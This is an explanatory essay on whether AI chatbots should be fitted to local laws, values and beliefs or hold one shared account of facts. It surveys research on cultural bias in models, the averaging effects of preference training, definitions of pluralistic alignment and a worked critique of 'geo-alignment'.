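# Should AI Systems Be Aligned to Local Realities or to One Shared Factual Reality?

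## What does it mean to align an AI to a local reality?

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. An alignment target is what developers train a model to match and judge it by, such as a set of values, one group's preferences, or the facts. Ordinary training uses one target for everybody. But chatbot users live under different laws, hold different values and sometimes believe different things about the world. Aligning an AI to a local reality means fitting its answers to some or all of the laws, values and beliefs of one country or community. Much of the disagreement about whether this is a good idea arises because some people are thinking of laws and others of values or beliefs.

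### How a language model comes by its outlook

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, in stages. They first collect and filter text from across the internet. During pre-training, which lasts weeks or months, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its internal connections whenever it makes a mistake. This produces a base model, which holds a broad range of information but does not yet behave like an assistant. In post-training, developers teach it to behave like one by having it imitate chosen examples and then rewarding the outputs that human raters prefer.

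Training text already has an outlook before human raters judge a model's answers. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the English training text of three open models and sorted the documents by political leaning. Every collection had more left-leaning than right-leaning documents, with ratios from 1.66 to 6.29. The researchers then gave the models 239 policy statements from European voting-advice websites, each in 72 wordings, and compared the answers with the positions in the text on eight policy issues. The correlation was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match, and it was present in most of the base models, which had not yet been trained on raters' preferences. A correlation over eight issues does not prove that the text caused the answers, but it fits the broader judgement in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus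 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) that the choice of pre-training data greatly affects a system's capabilities and propensities.

Companies also write rules. OpenAI (2025) publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and trains the models to follow it. Askell and Carlsmith wrote most of the constitution that sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its model Claude. The last method is to give the model instructions at the time of use. OpenAI ranks its own rules above instructions from the developer who builds a product on the model, and the developer's instructions above the user's. A developer might instruct the model to assume Estonian law, and a user might mention living in Tallinn. Such an instruction takes a minute to change, whereas new training text can mean repeating weeks of computation.

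### Why feedback training yields one average target

In the usual form of feedback training, raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer *a* a score *u(a)* such that the scores predict the raters' choices:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}}$$

Developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. The formula has no term for who the rater is. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information "hidden context" and illustrates it with an imaginary chatbot for college applicants, whose users rate whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of the raters are well off and prefer other content, while 20% want the grant information,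 the best-fitting scores put the other content ahead for every user by the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. The chatbot therefore mentions the grant less, even to students who cannot afford college without it. How much they need it doesn't affect the scores, because each comparison records only which answer the rater preferred.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved that the learned scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule based on how often each answer wins on average against the alternatives, which can produce a different winner from majority rule. For example, suppose raters from two countries compare three answers. In the first country, which supplies 55% of the raters, everyone prefers A to B and B to C. In the second, everyone prefers B to C and C to A. Answer A wins 55% of its comparisons with each rival. B wins 45% against A but all of them against C, an average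 of 72.5%, so the trained chatbot favours B in both countries, although most raters put A first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that a large group can end up dissatisfied and that rare but important preferences can disappear in the averaging.

Experiments with real models support some of this. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) compared models' answers, before and after alignment training, with survey answers from people in several countries, using a distance on which zero means identical spreads of opinion. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for Japanese answers and from 0.36 to 0.52 for American ones. On this test, training moved the model away from both groups and towards a narrower set of answers, rather than towards Americans at the expense of the Japanese. GPT-3's distances from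 the two groups barely changed, and all of these models are now old.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on survey answers from two opposed groups at a time, such as Democrats and Republicans, mixed in eleven different proportions. On questions covered in training, the models sided with the larger group more often than its share of the data. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers came close to matching the proportions in the data. A second round of training on balanced data could remove an existing lean with one training method but left it almost intact with another, which matters to anyone hoping to localize a finished model.

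### Five things that "local reality" can mean

Surface conventions are the ways people in a place write and speak. For example, 03/04 means the third of April to a user in London and the fourth of March to a user in Chicago. These conventions also include what a word brings to mind. Stanford HAI, a research institute, describes a test in which Nigerian English speakers identified chicken as what they eat with jollof rice around Christmas, while American speakers identified it as a fast food that comes in strips.

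A place-dependent fact is a claim whose truth depends on where or when it applies. *Whose Truth?* (Janowicz, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of the decongestant pseudoephedrine, which is sold over the counter in some countries but requires a prescription in others. Oregon and Mississippi required a prescription until 2022. When the researchers asked several AI systems about the drug in June 2025, some gave only the American answer. But a claim that specifies the place and date, such as "Oregon required a prescription for pseudoephedrine in 2021", is true or false for everyone, wherever they live.

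Values are separate from facts. People in two countries may agree on every fact about divorce and still disagree about whether it is morally acceptable.

A frame is a choice of words, emphasis and context that changes how facts are presented without changing the facts. British histories long called the Indian uprising of 1857 a mutiny, and many Indian histories call it the First War of Independence, but both can give all the same dates and battles.

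That leaves disputed facts, which are claims that communities or governments disagree about, even if the evidence settles them. For example, a community may believe that a vaccine is dangerous when trials have found it safe. The evidence leaves other disputes open, such as how many people died in a massacre that nobody could investigate.

Real cases often mix several of these. India and Pakistan both claim Kashmir, for example. Which army holds which valley is a question of fact, who ought to govern is a question of law and values, and whether to say "occupied" or "administered" is a question of framing. The two governments also give contradictory accounts of what has happened there. Google Maps draws different borders depending on where the viewer is. Janowicz and colleagues hold that an AI cannot make statements about Kashmir at all without knowing the user's origin and location.

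### Talking past each other

Most people who ask for local AI want it to reflect local conventions, local values and facts that vary by place. Vivek Raghavan, co-founder of the Indian company Sarvam AI, wants models that work in Indian languages and by voice, according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes local relevance in terms of languages and accents, laws, and cultural norms and values. Janowicz and colleagues mostly discuss medicines, drinking ages and attitudes to privacy.

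Critics usually mean the other two. In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) accept a model adopting local languages, holidays and legal defaults, except for imperial units. They also want it to respect a wide range of values, and they consider career advice incompetent if it ignores a culture's reliance on family in old age. They object to a model repeating a population's misconceptions or asserting a falsehood because a government requires it.

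The division between values and facts is not clean. Kazeev and Phan also reject some values, such as the acceptance of bribery as a normal way of getting things done. On the other side, Janowicz and colleagues include what is "truthful" among the things that can vary between regions. Rules about values can also affect which facts a chatbot reports. Gardels recounts in *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment* that China's internet regulator has required AI-generated content to embody "core socialist values" and to contain nothing that "undermines national unity". That rule affects which events a chatbot may report when asked about a separatist protest. Gardels once asked the Chinese AI entrepreneur Kai-Fu Lee whether censorship would keep China's models from reflecting reality accurately. Lee replied that different cultural zones will censor different things. His answer addressed sensitivities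 instead of accuracy, and the same shift occurs in much of the debate.

### Two pure positions and a mixed one

At one pole, an AI should fit each community's picture of the world. Janowicz and colleagues give this a formal shape. For a question *q* and a place *g*, let *L* be the spread of answers that would be locally appropriate and *S* the spread that the system produces. The system is "geo-aligned" if the difference *D* between the two stays below a small tolerance ε for every question and every place:

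$$D\big(L(\cdot \mid q,g),\, S(\cdot \mid q,g)\big) < \varepsilon$$

In one invented example, the right mix of American answers about buying pseudoephedrine is 80% "with an ID", 15% "requires prescription" and 5% a warning about doping rules in sport. A system's score is its difference from that mix, so lower is better. A system that almost always gives the first answer scores 0.771, while one that gives the three answers 70%, 20% and 10% of the time scores 0.029.

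The definition has no separate term for truth, so its meaning depends on what "locally appropriate" includes. A reader who counts accuracy as part of being appropriate will get a very different system from one who counts only local agreement. Janowicz and colleagues stop short of making every answer local, since they say that a question about the speed of light needs no geographic adjustment. The forum essay *Societal and technological progress* goes further. It rejects the assumption that rational people will eventually converge, treats disagreement as permanent, and accepts that this means giving up the distinction between fact and opinion "in important ways", chiefly on moral questions.

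The opposite view is that an AI should hold the same picture of the world everywhere and treat local differences only as facts about places. A user in Delhi would get the same account of Kashmir, in the same terms, as a user in Lahore. In the strictest version, the AI also holds the same values everywhere. In *It's a large improvement over how AI companies were training ethics*, one reviewer sees a tendency toward this in Claude's constitution, which, as the reviewer reads it, never instructs Claude to be good by the standards of the culture it is dealing with.

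The mixed position lets some things vary and fixes others. Kazeev and Phan in effect propose a minimum standard of accuracy that no local adaptation may override, together with requirements of competence, honesty and lawfulness. OpenAI's 2026 statement has a similar rule for its own consumer products, under which localization may change language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". The two differ on framing. OpenAI's rule fixes the balance of facts, which leaves little room for local emphasis, while Kazeev and Phan would let a model choose what to stress and when to say it, as an honest doctor does, provided it makes nothing up. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec says that localization should never override the company's more binding principles, "except as it relates to legal compliance".

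### Where the debate came from

The idea of aligning an AI to a local reality began with the question of whose values an aligned AI would have. A forum post called *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* illustrated the problem with a battlefield robot. The procurement office that ordered it, the lieutenant, the sergeants, the soldiers, the enemy and the civilians may all want different things from it. Researchers then began comparing models with opinion surveys and found that many models leaned towards the views of wealthy, liberal Americans. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the "Silicon Valley default".

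In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues published a roadmap for pluralistic alignment, which means designing AI to represent or serve people with differing values and perspectives. They distinguished three approaches: presenting the range of reasonable views, adopting a requested view, or matching the spread of opinion in a population. The literature has grown quickly since. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) reviewed 70 works and found that countries and regions were among the common points of comparison. They also caution that a model can reproduce a country's dominant norm and miss the disagreement within that country, so "local" does not specify whose views are meant.

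National versions of chatbots have been under discussion since 2025, and governments have become involved. Through its OpenAI for Countries programme, OpenAI is adapting its models with national partners, and by February 2026 it was piloting a version of ChatGPT for Estonian students that follows the local curriculum. Other countries want their own models. India's foreign minister told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that states should be free to build AI in line with their national priorities (IANS, *India backs sovereign AI models at UN*, 2026). Such projects are called sovereign AI, meaning AI that a state builds, adapts or controls to serve national aims. But building a model at home does not guarantee that it will have a local outlook. *PLURAL* (2026), which presents a dataset for training models on the values of different regions, cites evidence that regional models are often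 "fluent but foreign", meaning that they handle the local language well but still reflect American values.

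## Why might an AI need to reflect the place and community it serves?

Supporters of local alignment make four main arguments: local knowledge makes answers more accurate, no model is neutral, communities whose knowledge rarely appears in training text deserve a fair hearing, and people should govern the systems that act among them. Supporters often treat these as one argument, although they lead to different conclusions. For example, someone can want a chatbot to answer questions about Polish tenancy law accurately without wanting it to reflect Polish views on abortion or repeat a Polish government's version of a disputed event.

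### Advice has to work where people live

People usually ask for advice because they plan to act on it, and a chatbot that ignores local laws, institutions and customs will give some of them advice that fails. If a user lives in a country that requires a prescription for pseudoephedrine, and the chatbot says none is needed because that is the rule in the United States, the user will make a wasted trip to the pharmacy. In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues point out that people in some settings value bluntness as honesty while others expect indirectness and attention to rank, so a model trained on only one set of habits will seem rude or obtuse elsewhere. They attribute much of this problem to missing context. A human adviser can see who is asking and where, but a chatbot often has only the typed question, so its developers choose defaults bland enough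 for the strictest setting.

A critic can accept all of this and still deny that the AI needs a local picture of the world, because a single account of the facts that included each country's rules would give the right answer everywhere. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of whether a 20-year-old American woman is old enough to drive. The answer should be the same whether developers tell a model that she is the user, tell it to play her, or ask it about her.

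Defenders of localization can reply that customs are harder to look up than driving ages. Someone deciding whether to turn down a distant job to stay near their parents has to consider how the parents and neighbours will react, which depends on those people's ideas of duty. But an adviser can predict the reaction without holding the same ideas. The argument from competence therefore supports a model knowing place-dependent facts and understanding local values well, but not holding those values. It also counts against repeating local falsehoods, since advice based on a false belief tends to fail.

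### A model that adapts to nobody still has an outlook

A company might hope to avoid the whole problem by adapting its model to nobody. Critics argue that the result would not be neutral:

1. A model that advises people on how to live has to favour some answers over others.
2. It acquires those tendencies from its training text, its raters and its maker's rules.
3. The tendencies match the values of some populations better than those of others.
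4. So a company that declines to adapt its model gives everyone an outlook that belongs to some.

Steps 1 and 2 are hard to dispute, given how developers train models. Most of the research concerns step 3, which researchers usually test by asking models the same questions that pollsters ask people.

In 2024 Tao and colleagues put ten questions from the Integrated Values Surveys to five of OpenAI's GPT models. They plotted the answers on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which charts national values on two axes. One axis runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from "survival" values (economic and physical security) to "self-expression" values (individual autonomy). All five models landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries, as *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. When the researchers told the later models to answer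 as someone from a particular country, the answers moved closer to that country's for 71–81% of countries, but they still leaned toward English-speaking and Protestant European values.

Newer models show a similar pattern within Europe. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They asked each question 20 times in English and compared the most common answer with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. For each person and question they calculated

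$$A = 1 - \frac{|a_{\text{person}} - a_{\text{model}}|}{R}$$

where *R* is the number of answer options, and then averaged over the questions. Swedes agreed with the models most and Bulgarians least. The gap between them was 0.09, which is a little under half a step on a five-point question. Agreement also rose with income and education, and Protestants scored about 0.05 higher than Muslims. The pattern was much the same for American, French and Chinese models.

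Opinion polls may be a poor guide to ordinary use, so Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested everyday requests. They showed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India a selection of prompts, each with four possible answers that differed mostly in their values. Someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss", for instance, might prefer a reply that draws on their faith or a secular one. They also collected 21 models' answers to the same prompts and used GPT-4o to classify them. In English, almost all the answers reflected secular and self-expressive values, which covered only 41% of people's preferences. Preferences varied widely within every country, so the models' usual answers don't suit many Americans either.

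The models could give other answers. When the researchers drew four separate answers to a prompt, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional one. When they asked for four answers representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. Wedgwood and colleagues found something similar with 101 questions from the World Values Survey. Asking GPT-5.4 to predict how a person from a given country would answer cut its average distance from that country's real answers from 0.343 to 0.270, on a scale where zero is a perfect match. Simply asking in the local language instead of English left three of the four models they tested slightly further from the country's real answers. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) found that six models made for Indian languages matched Indian values no better than global models did.

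In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked three leading models for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as arranged marriage and challenging a manager, on behalf of users from ten countries. Two other language models scored the 840 replies from 1, for putting the group first, to 5, for putting the individual first. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than survey answers from the user's country suggested, and for Nigeria the gap was 1.85 points. For Japan, the advice was more group-minded than the survey answers suggested, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to old stereotypes in the training text. The sizes of these gaps are uncertain because the study compares, for example, advice about an arranged marriage with a country's views on divorce, and a 3 may not mean the same thing on both scales.

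### How much of the evidence survives

Most of these tests treat a chatbot as a survey respondent, but chatbots answer surveys inconsistently. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models 180 opinion questions and changed only the layout, by reversing the order of the options or asking for an answer's full text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the answers of people in different countries. They also revisited a finding that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. The original test had forced the model to choose, and when Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o picked it every time. They conclude that a narrow test can mislead, not that such tests are worthless.

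Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the map test with twelve models, including four from China and one built for Arabic speakers. They asked everything in English and varied the wording and tone of the instructions. For each model *m* and question *q*, they compared noise with signal:

$$\text{NSR}(m,q) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q) + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

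Here σ_seed is how much the answer varies when the researchers repeat the same prompt, σ_prompt is how much it varies when they reword the instructions, and σ_culture is the spread between the models' average answers. The noise exceeded the signal in 49 of 117 cases, or 42%. A change of tone alone moved one model 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its original answer in 25 of 29 rewordings.

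This result is compatible with a Western default, because σ_culture measures only the differences between models. If every model had the same Western outlook, σ_culture would be close to zero and the ratio would be enormous. A high ratio therefore undermines statements such as "this model is more Danish than that one", but it cannot refute the claim that all the models lean the same way. In fact, all ten models that answered enough questions to have a position landed in the self-expressive half of the map, including the Chinese ones. On the axis from traditional to secular values, they fell on both sides of the middle, with positions from −1.7 to 4.0.

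Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that training text explains the lean, because models trained heavily on Chinese text share it. But they used only English, and the language used may partly explain the lean, since Zhang and colleagues found a weaker lean in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi. Other studies have contrary findings. *Population Fidelity* (2026) describes research on "machine bias", in which models misrepresent social groups in ways that vary arbitrarily between models and topics. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) mentions a test in which GPT-4's answers matched Chinese values better than American ones.

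The evidence supports a modest version of step 3. In English, current models tend to give answers that favour individual autonomy, and within Europe they agree most with richer, better-educated people in the north and west. The evidence does not support placing models precisely on a cultural map, or claiming that they have a fixed cultural character that shows on every topic.

Step 4 also has a weakness, because a national setting would not be neutral either. Wightman and colleagues found that a person's country explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in how well people agreed with a model, roughly as much as or more than fifteen social characteristics combined. Country and social characteristics together still left more than half the variation unexplained. A model that matched the average Bulgarian would therefore still misrepresent many Bulgarians. Defenders can answer that a local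 setting only has to fit more people than the current default does. That is a good answer where the default is far from nearly everyone's views, but not where a country is deeply divided.

The argument applies to values, such as whether divorce is acceptable, because a model cannot take a neutral position on them. It also applies to framing, since no choice of emphasis is neutral. It does not apply to facts, such as whether officials rigged an election, because a model can be right or wrong about them. *PLURAL* drew this line when turning survey answers into training data. Out of 59 groups of questions, it kept the 41 about what people ought to do and dropped the other 18, which covered personal habits and beliefs about how the world is, such as whether elections are fair.

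### Knowledge that seldom reaches the training data

Some of what people know never becomes digital text. Suppose that fishers on an island have known for generations where a certain fish spawns, but nobody has written it down. A model will answer from a government report that omits the spot, and if a fisher corrects it, the model may treat the correction as a mistake. Other people then miss useful information, and the fishers are not taken seriously as people who know something. Philosophers call this harm to the fishers epistemic injustice.

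*Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025) argues that this is more than an accident of data collection. It draws on Michel Foucault's idea that powerful institutions produce knowledge that makes their power seem normal. Only wealthy organisations can train large models, and alignment lets them decide which of the many views in the training text a model will repeat to users worldwide. Hiring raters from neglected communities may not help much, because data workers under pressure tend to give the answers they think the client wants. *Beyond Preference Aggregation* (Zhang and Lu) calls the outcome "algorithmic dispossession". Datasets and benchmarks favour knowledge that is easy to formalise, and other knowledge becomes secondary or unusable.

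But a belief's absence from the data is not evidence that it is true. A traditional cure may be as poorly documented as the spawning ground and still kill people. A model that deferred to every neglected belief would do the most harm to the communities it was supposed to respect.

A defender can reply that fairness applies to how an AI treats evidence, not to the verdict it reaches. On this view, developers should collect what the fishers know, and the model should indicate when it has little information about a place and weigh a resident's correction as testimony. This reply seems right to me in substance, but it changes what the argument supports.

 

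If fish spawn in the bay where local fishers say they do, that is also true for a marine biologist in Oslo, so listening to the fishers improves the one shared account rather than creating a separate local one. An argument for local facts would need the stronger claim that each community has its own standards of evidence and that an AI has no business ranking them.

Zhang and Lu also criticise their own side for treating "Indigenous communities" or "Global South users" as uniform groups with fixed preferences. A well-paid engineer and a content moderator in insecure work may have very little in common, even if they live in the same country. Zhang and Lu would give more say to the people most exposed to harm from AI, whatever their culture, which is a different aim from fitting a model to a place.

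### Who sets the rules

When a school or a public office uses a chatbot, the chatbot applies rules about what is polite, harmful or permissible. AI companies now write most of these rules, and users cannot vote the companies out. People in a democracy expect a say in the rules they live under, so the argument from self-government is that communities should set the norms for the AI systems used within them.

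LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, reaches a similar view through economics. A principal-agent problem arises when a principal delegates a task to an agent whose aims or information differ from its own. An AI system has many principals, including its developer, its users and the people its decisions affect, and they want different things. In predictive policing, for example, the most affected neighbourhoods have the least power to correct the system. Better engineering cannot settle whose interests should count, so LaCroix asks whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost", and wants institutions where affected people can contest the answer.

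Peter and Devlin propose to decentralise alignment by fitting it to a particular use, leaving room for conflicting views and giving communities real control. They consider consultation too weak. They report that Anthropic gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans but adopted only one of those principles in its later models. They also work through two imaginary cases with very different outcomes.

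One case is a video game whose characters speak using a language model. Each community would train its own portrayal with LoRA, a technique that stores changes to a model in a small separate file. The community could license this file to game studios and withdraw it if it disliked a storyline. Communities would not need to agree with one another, and a dissatisfied subgroup could make its own version.

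The other case is a chatbot that informs voters before an election. Peter and Devlin want local democratic institutions to run it instead of foreign companies, but they also want central oversight, consistent answers for all users and a spread of political views. The chatbot would draw on an agreed set of sources, curated by public institutions, trusted third parties or a group of political parties. They reject a separate chatbot for each party because it could create echo chambers. So even in a proposal to decentralise alignment, voters would share one pool of information, although local institutions would choose its contents.

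The main difficulty for self-government is that communities rarely decide anything as a body. A government, a religious leadership or a majority decides in the community's name, and dissenters then have to live with a chatbot that enforces norms they reject. Letting subgroups break away solves this for game characters, but a state school may have only one chatbot for all its pupils. A better reply is that company control has the same defect and is worse, since it gives no one in the community a vote, but this reply works only where residents can challenge the community's decision.

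Self-government is a reason for an AI to follow local values and rules of conduct. A parliament can set the drinking age by vote, but a vote can't determine how many people died in a flood. The parliament can still decide whom to trust to count the dead, which gives it some influence over which facts an AI reports.

### Norms as a patchwork

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind but write in a personal capacity, make a more general case for local norms. They borrow an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a large, many-coloured quilt. Each community is a patch with its own norms, and the stitches are the conventions, courts, legislatures and habits of compromise that let people live together without agreeing on values.

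On this "appropriateness" view, no single pattern exists that all the patches will eventually match, so AI developers should not look for one. An AI fails when it behaves wrongly for its setting. A mildly offensive joke may be fine from a comedy-writing assistant and unacceptable from a technical support one. Leibo and colleagues therefore want AI systems to have more information about their surroundings, learn continually from people's approval and disapproval, and follow norms that communities help shape. Users, app developers, platforms and regulators would share the decisions, while the company behind the underlying model would maintain basic safety limits.

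A universal minimum of moral rules is hard to write. The philosopher Michael Walzer distinguished "thin" morality, meaning abstract principles such as avoiding harm, from the "thick" morality of a particular culture, with its detailed ideas of honour, duty or piety. Leibo and colleagues argue that people cannot tell which of their own culture's rules are thin and which are thick, because their neighbours punish violations of both in the same way. A developer who tries to write down only the universal rules will therefore include some local ones without noticing.

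One reader of the forum version objected that some practices are atrocities even if a community considers them essential to its culture. The essay argues that pluralism does not mean "anything goes", and that societies can condemn acts such as war crimes as a practical way to protect coexistence, without treating the condemnation as a timeless truth. This gives a clear reason to oppose practices that threaten peace between groups, but a weaker reason to object when a community quietly mistreats its own members and nobody outside is affected.

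Leibo and colleagues also doubt convergence on factual questions. They hold that what people call facts depends on epistemic norms, or standards for good evidence, which vary between cultures. Some people trust repeatable experiments, others sacred texts or the wisdom of elders. In support, they cite research showing that people rely on inherited practices without understanding why they work.

That research supports a narrower conclusion, that cultures justify a practice differently even though it works the same way for everyone. A cook who soaks a poisonous root before serving it may not know that soaking removes the toxin, but anyone who skips the step will fall ill. Leibo and colleagues separate disagreements that better information might resolve from those that stem from incompatible values, which restores much of the distinction they set out to reject. In a reply to a reader, one of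 them accepted that fetal alcohol syndrome affects emotional control, calling this "true in the sense that you can measure it". Their examples of permanent disagreement concern fairness, manners and whether people have souls. They give no example in which an AI should tell one community that a medicine works and another that it does not.

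## How can a model be made to fit different communities?

To fit a model to a community, developers must first decide what counts as a good fit. The 2024 roadmap by Sorensen and colleagues formally defines three kinds of pluralism, and much of the later research uses these definitions.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. If *W(x)* is the set of all reasonable answers to a question *x*, a model *M* is Overton-pluralistic when

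$$M(x) = W(x)$$

for every question. Its reply contains all the reasonable answers and no unreasonable ones, usually by setting out several views in one text.

Steerable pluralism means that a model can adopt a perspective on request. The perspective might be a culture, a school of philosophy or a single value. A model is steerable across a set of perspectives if, when asked to adopt any one of them, it gives a reply that is consistent with that perspective or follows from it.

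Distributional pluralism is about frequency. A model has it, with respect to a population *G*, if it is as likely to give each answer *y* as the members of that population are:

$$P_M(y \mid x) = P_G(y \mid x)$$

Wu and Bodhwani apply all three definitions to the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets. Suppose that 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions and 20% want no change. An Overton-pluralistic chatbot explains all three positions to everyone who asks. A steerable chatbot that is told to prioritize access for people with limited mobility reasons from that priority and might recommend exemptions. A distributionally pluralistic chatbot can give a single answer each time, but it argues for broad expansion in 50% of its conversations, for exemptions in 30% and for no change in 20%.

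That last behaviour would be odd in an adviser, since two neighbours could ask the same question and get opposite advice by chance. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it mainly for simulating a population, such as to test a survey before paying for real respondents. They think Overton pluralism suits advice because it encourages people to weigh several views, but it needs long replies. A single model may be unable to satisfy every definition at once. In the street example, the view that 20% of residents hold appears in every Overton reply but in only one out of five distributional replies.

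A model that matches a whole population well can also be very wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size. In one, 80% of people prefer option A, and in the other 20% do. A model that swaps the two groups still correctly predicts that half the population prefers A, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points. A model could likewise match India's average while misrepresenting both Hindus and Muslims.

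### What counts as a reasonable answer

Overton pluralism depends on which answers are reasonable. The roadmap defines an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Developers may then add their own restrictions, such as safety rules. The roadmap defines an answer as correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it.

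The word "or" lets a factual claim count as reasonable because it is popular, even if the evidence doesn't support it. Suppose trials have found a vaccine safe, but a third of a country believes it is dangerous. That belief would be included because so many people hold it. Sorensen and colleagues introduce the window of reasonable answers for questions with no single established answer, so one could argue that it doesn't apply here. But their formal definition doesn't say that a correct answer excludes popular alternatives.

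They warn that a badly drawn window could lead a model into false balance, where it presents a weak position as the equal of a strong one. They suggest stating the support or the certainty behind each answer, though they add that the models of the time struggled to do this. For the vaccine, these would give a reader very different information, since "a third of people believe this" is about opinion in the country and "large trials found no such harm" is about the vaccine itself.

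The other two definitions need similar limits. Someone has to decide which perspectives a steerable model may adopt, and Sorensen and colleagues would allow developers to rule out hate speech. They also warn that steering a model by a broad label, such as a nationality, can produce stereotypes. A distributional model repeats a harmful opinion as often as people hold it, unless developers also restrict it to reasonable answers. Sorensen and colleagues do not settle who should make these decisions.

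Overton pluralism also leaves open whether the range of reasonable answers should be the same everywhere. Opinions on divorce cover a different range in Manila than in Stockholm, so a model might need a different set of answers for each. Researchers have hardly examined this. Of the 70 works that Wu and Bodhwani reviewed, 29 specified both a kind of pluralism and a human population to measure it against. Four of those dealt with Overton pluralism, and none of the four compared countries.

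### Geo-alignment and the gap in its definition

Janowicz and colleagues think that listing every reasonable answer is the wrong approach to many local questions. A user who wants to know whether to bring an ID to the pharmacy doesn't need pages of legal text on how each American state regulates pseudoephedrine. They instead propose geo-alignment, which amounts to distributional pluralism for a particular place and time. The system's distribution of answers *S* has to stay close to the locally appropriate distribution *L*.

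In their worked example they measure the difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two spreads of probability:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(L \,\|\, S) = \sum_{o} L(o)\, \ln\frac{L(o)}{S(o)}$$

For each possible answer *o*, the formula compares how often the answer should appear with how often it does appear, and gives more weight to answers that should be common. A perfect match scores zero. Splitting the pseudoephedrine scores by answer shows where the two imaginary systems, S₁ and S₂, go wrong:

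| Answer | L | S₁ | Contribution to S₁'s score | S₂ | Contribution to S₂'s score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an ID | 0.80 | 0.998 | −0.177 | 0.70 | 0.107 |
| Requires prescription | 0.15 | 0.001 | 0.752 | 0.20 | −0.043 |
| Careful with doping | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.196 | 0.10 | −0.035 |
| Total | | | about 0.77 | | about 0.03 |

Nearly all of S₁'s penalty comes from the prescription answer, which it gives once in a thousand times instead of 150. S₂ mentions doping twice as often as it should, but this adds almost nothing to its penalty. The spread of weight in *L* partly makes up for missing information. If the system had the user's state and the date, one rule would apply, and *L* ought to put nearly all its weight on that rule.

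The definition runs into trouble when a community is wrong about something. Suppose that 90% of the people in a valley believe that water from a local spring cures diabetes, and careful tests have shown that it doesn't. If a developer sets *L* by what people in the valley believe, it puts 0.9 on the false answer and 0.1 on the true one. A model that tells the truth 95% of the time then scores

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.05} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.95} \approx 2.60 - 0.23 \approx 2.38$$

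which is three times worse than S₁ in the pseudoephedrine example. A model that repeats the falsehood as often as the residents do scores 0, a perfect result. Even a model that asserts the falsehood 99.9% of the time scores about 0.37. A model that never asserts it has an infinite score, because the formula divides by zero. A different measure of distance would remove the infinity, but a perfect copy of *L* would still score 0.

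Defenders of geo-alignment can reply that "appropriate" doesn't have to mean "believed locally". Janowicz and colleagues call *L* hypothetical and don't say it should come from an opinion poll. A developer could decide that the appropriate spread for the spring is 0.95 on the true answer and 0.05 on the false one. The scores then reverse, with the truthful model getting 0 and the one that copies the residents getting about 1.99.

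This reply works only because the developer has decided what is true before using the formula. A health ministry, a polling company and a council of elders might each supply a different *L* for the same valley, and the formula would work with any of them. A separate accuracy requirement could solve this problem.

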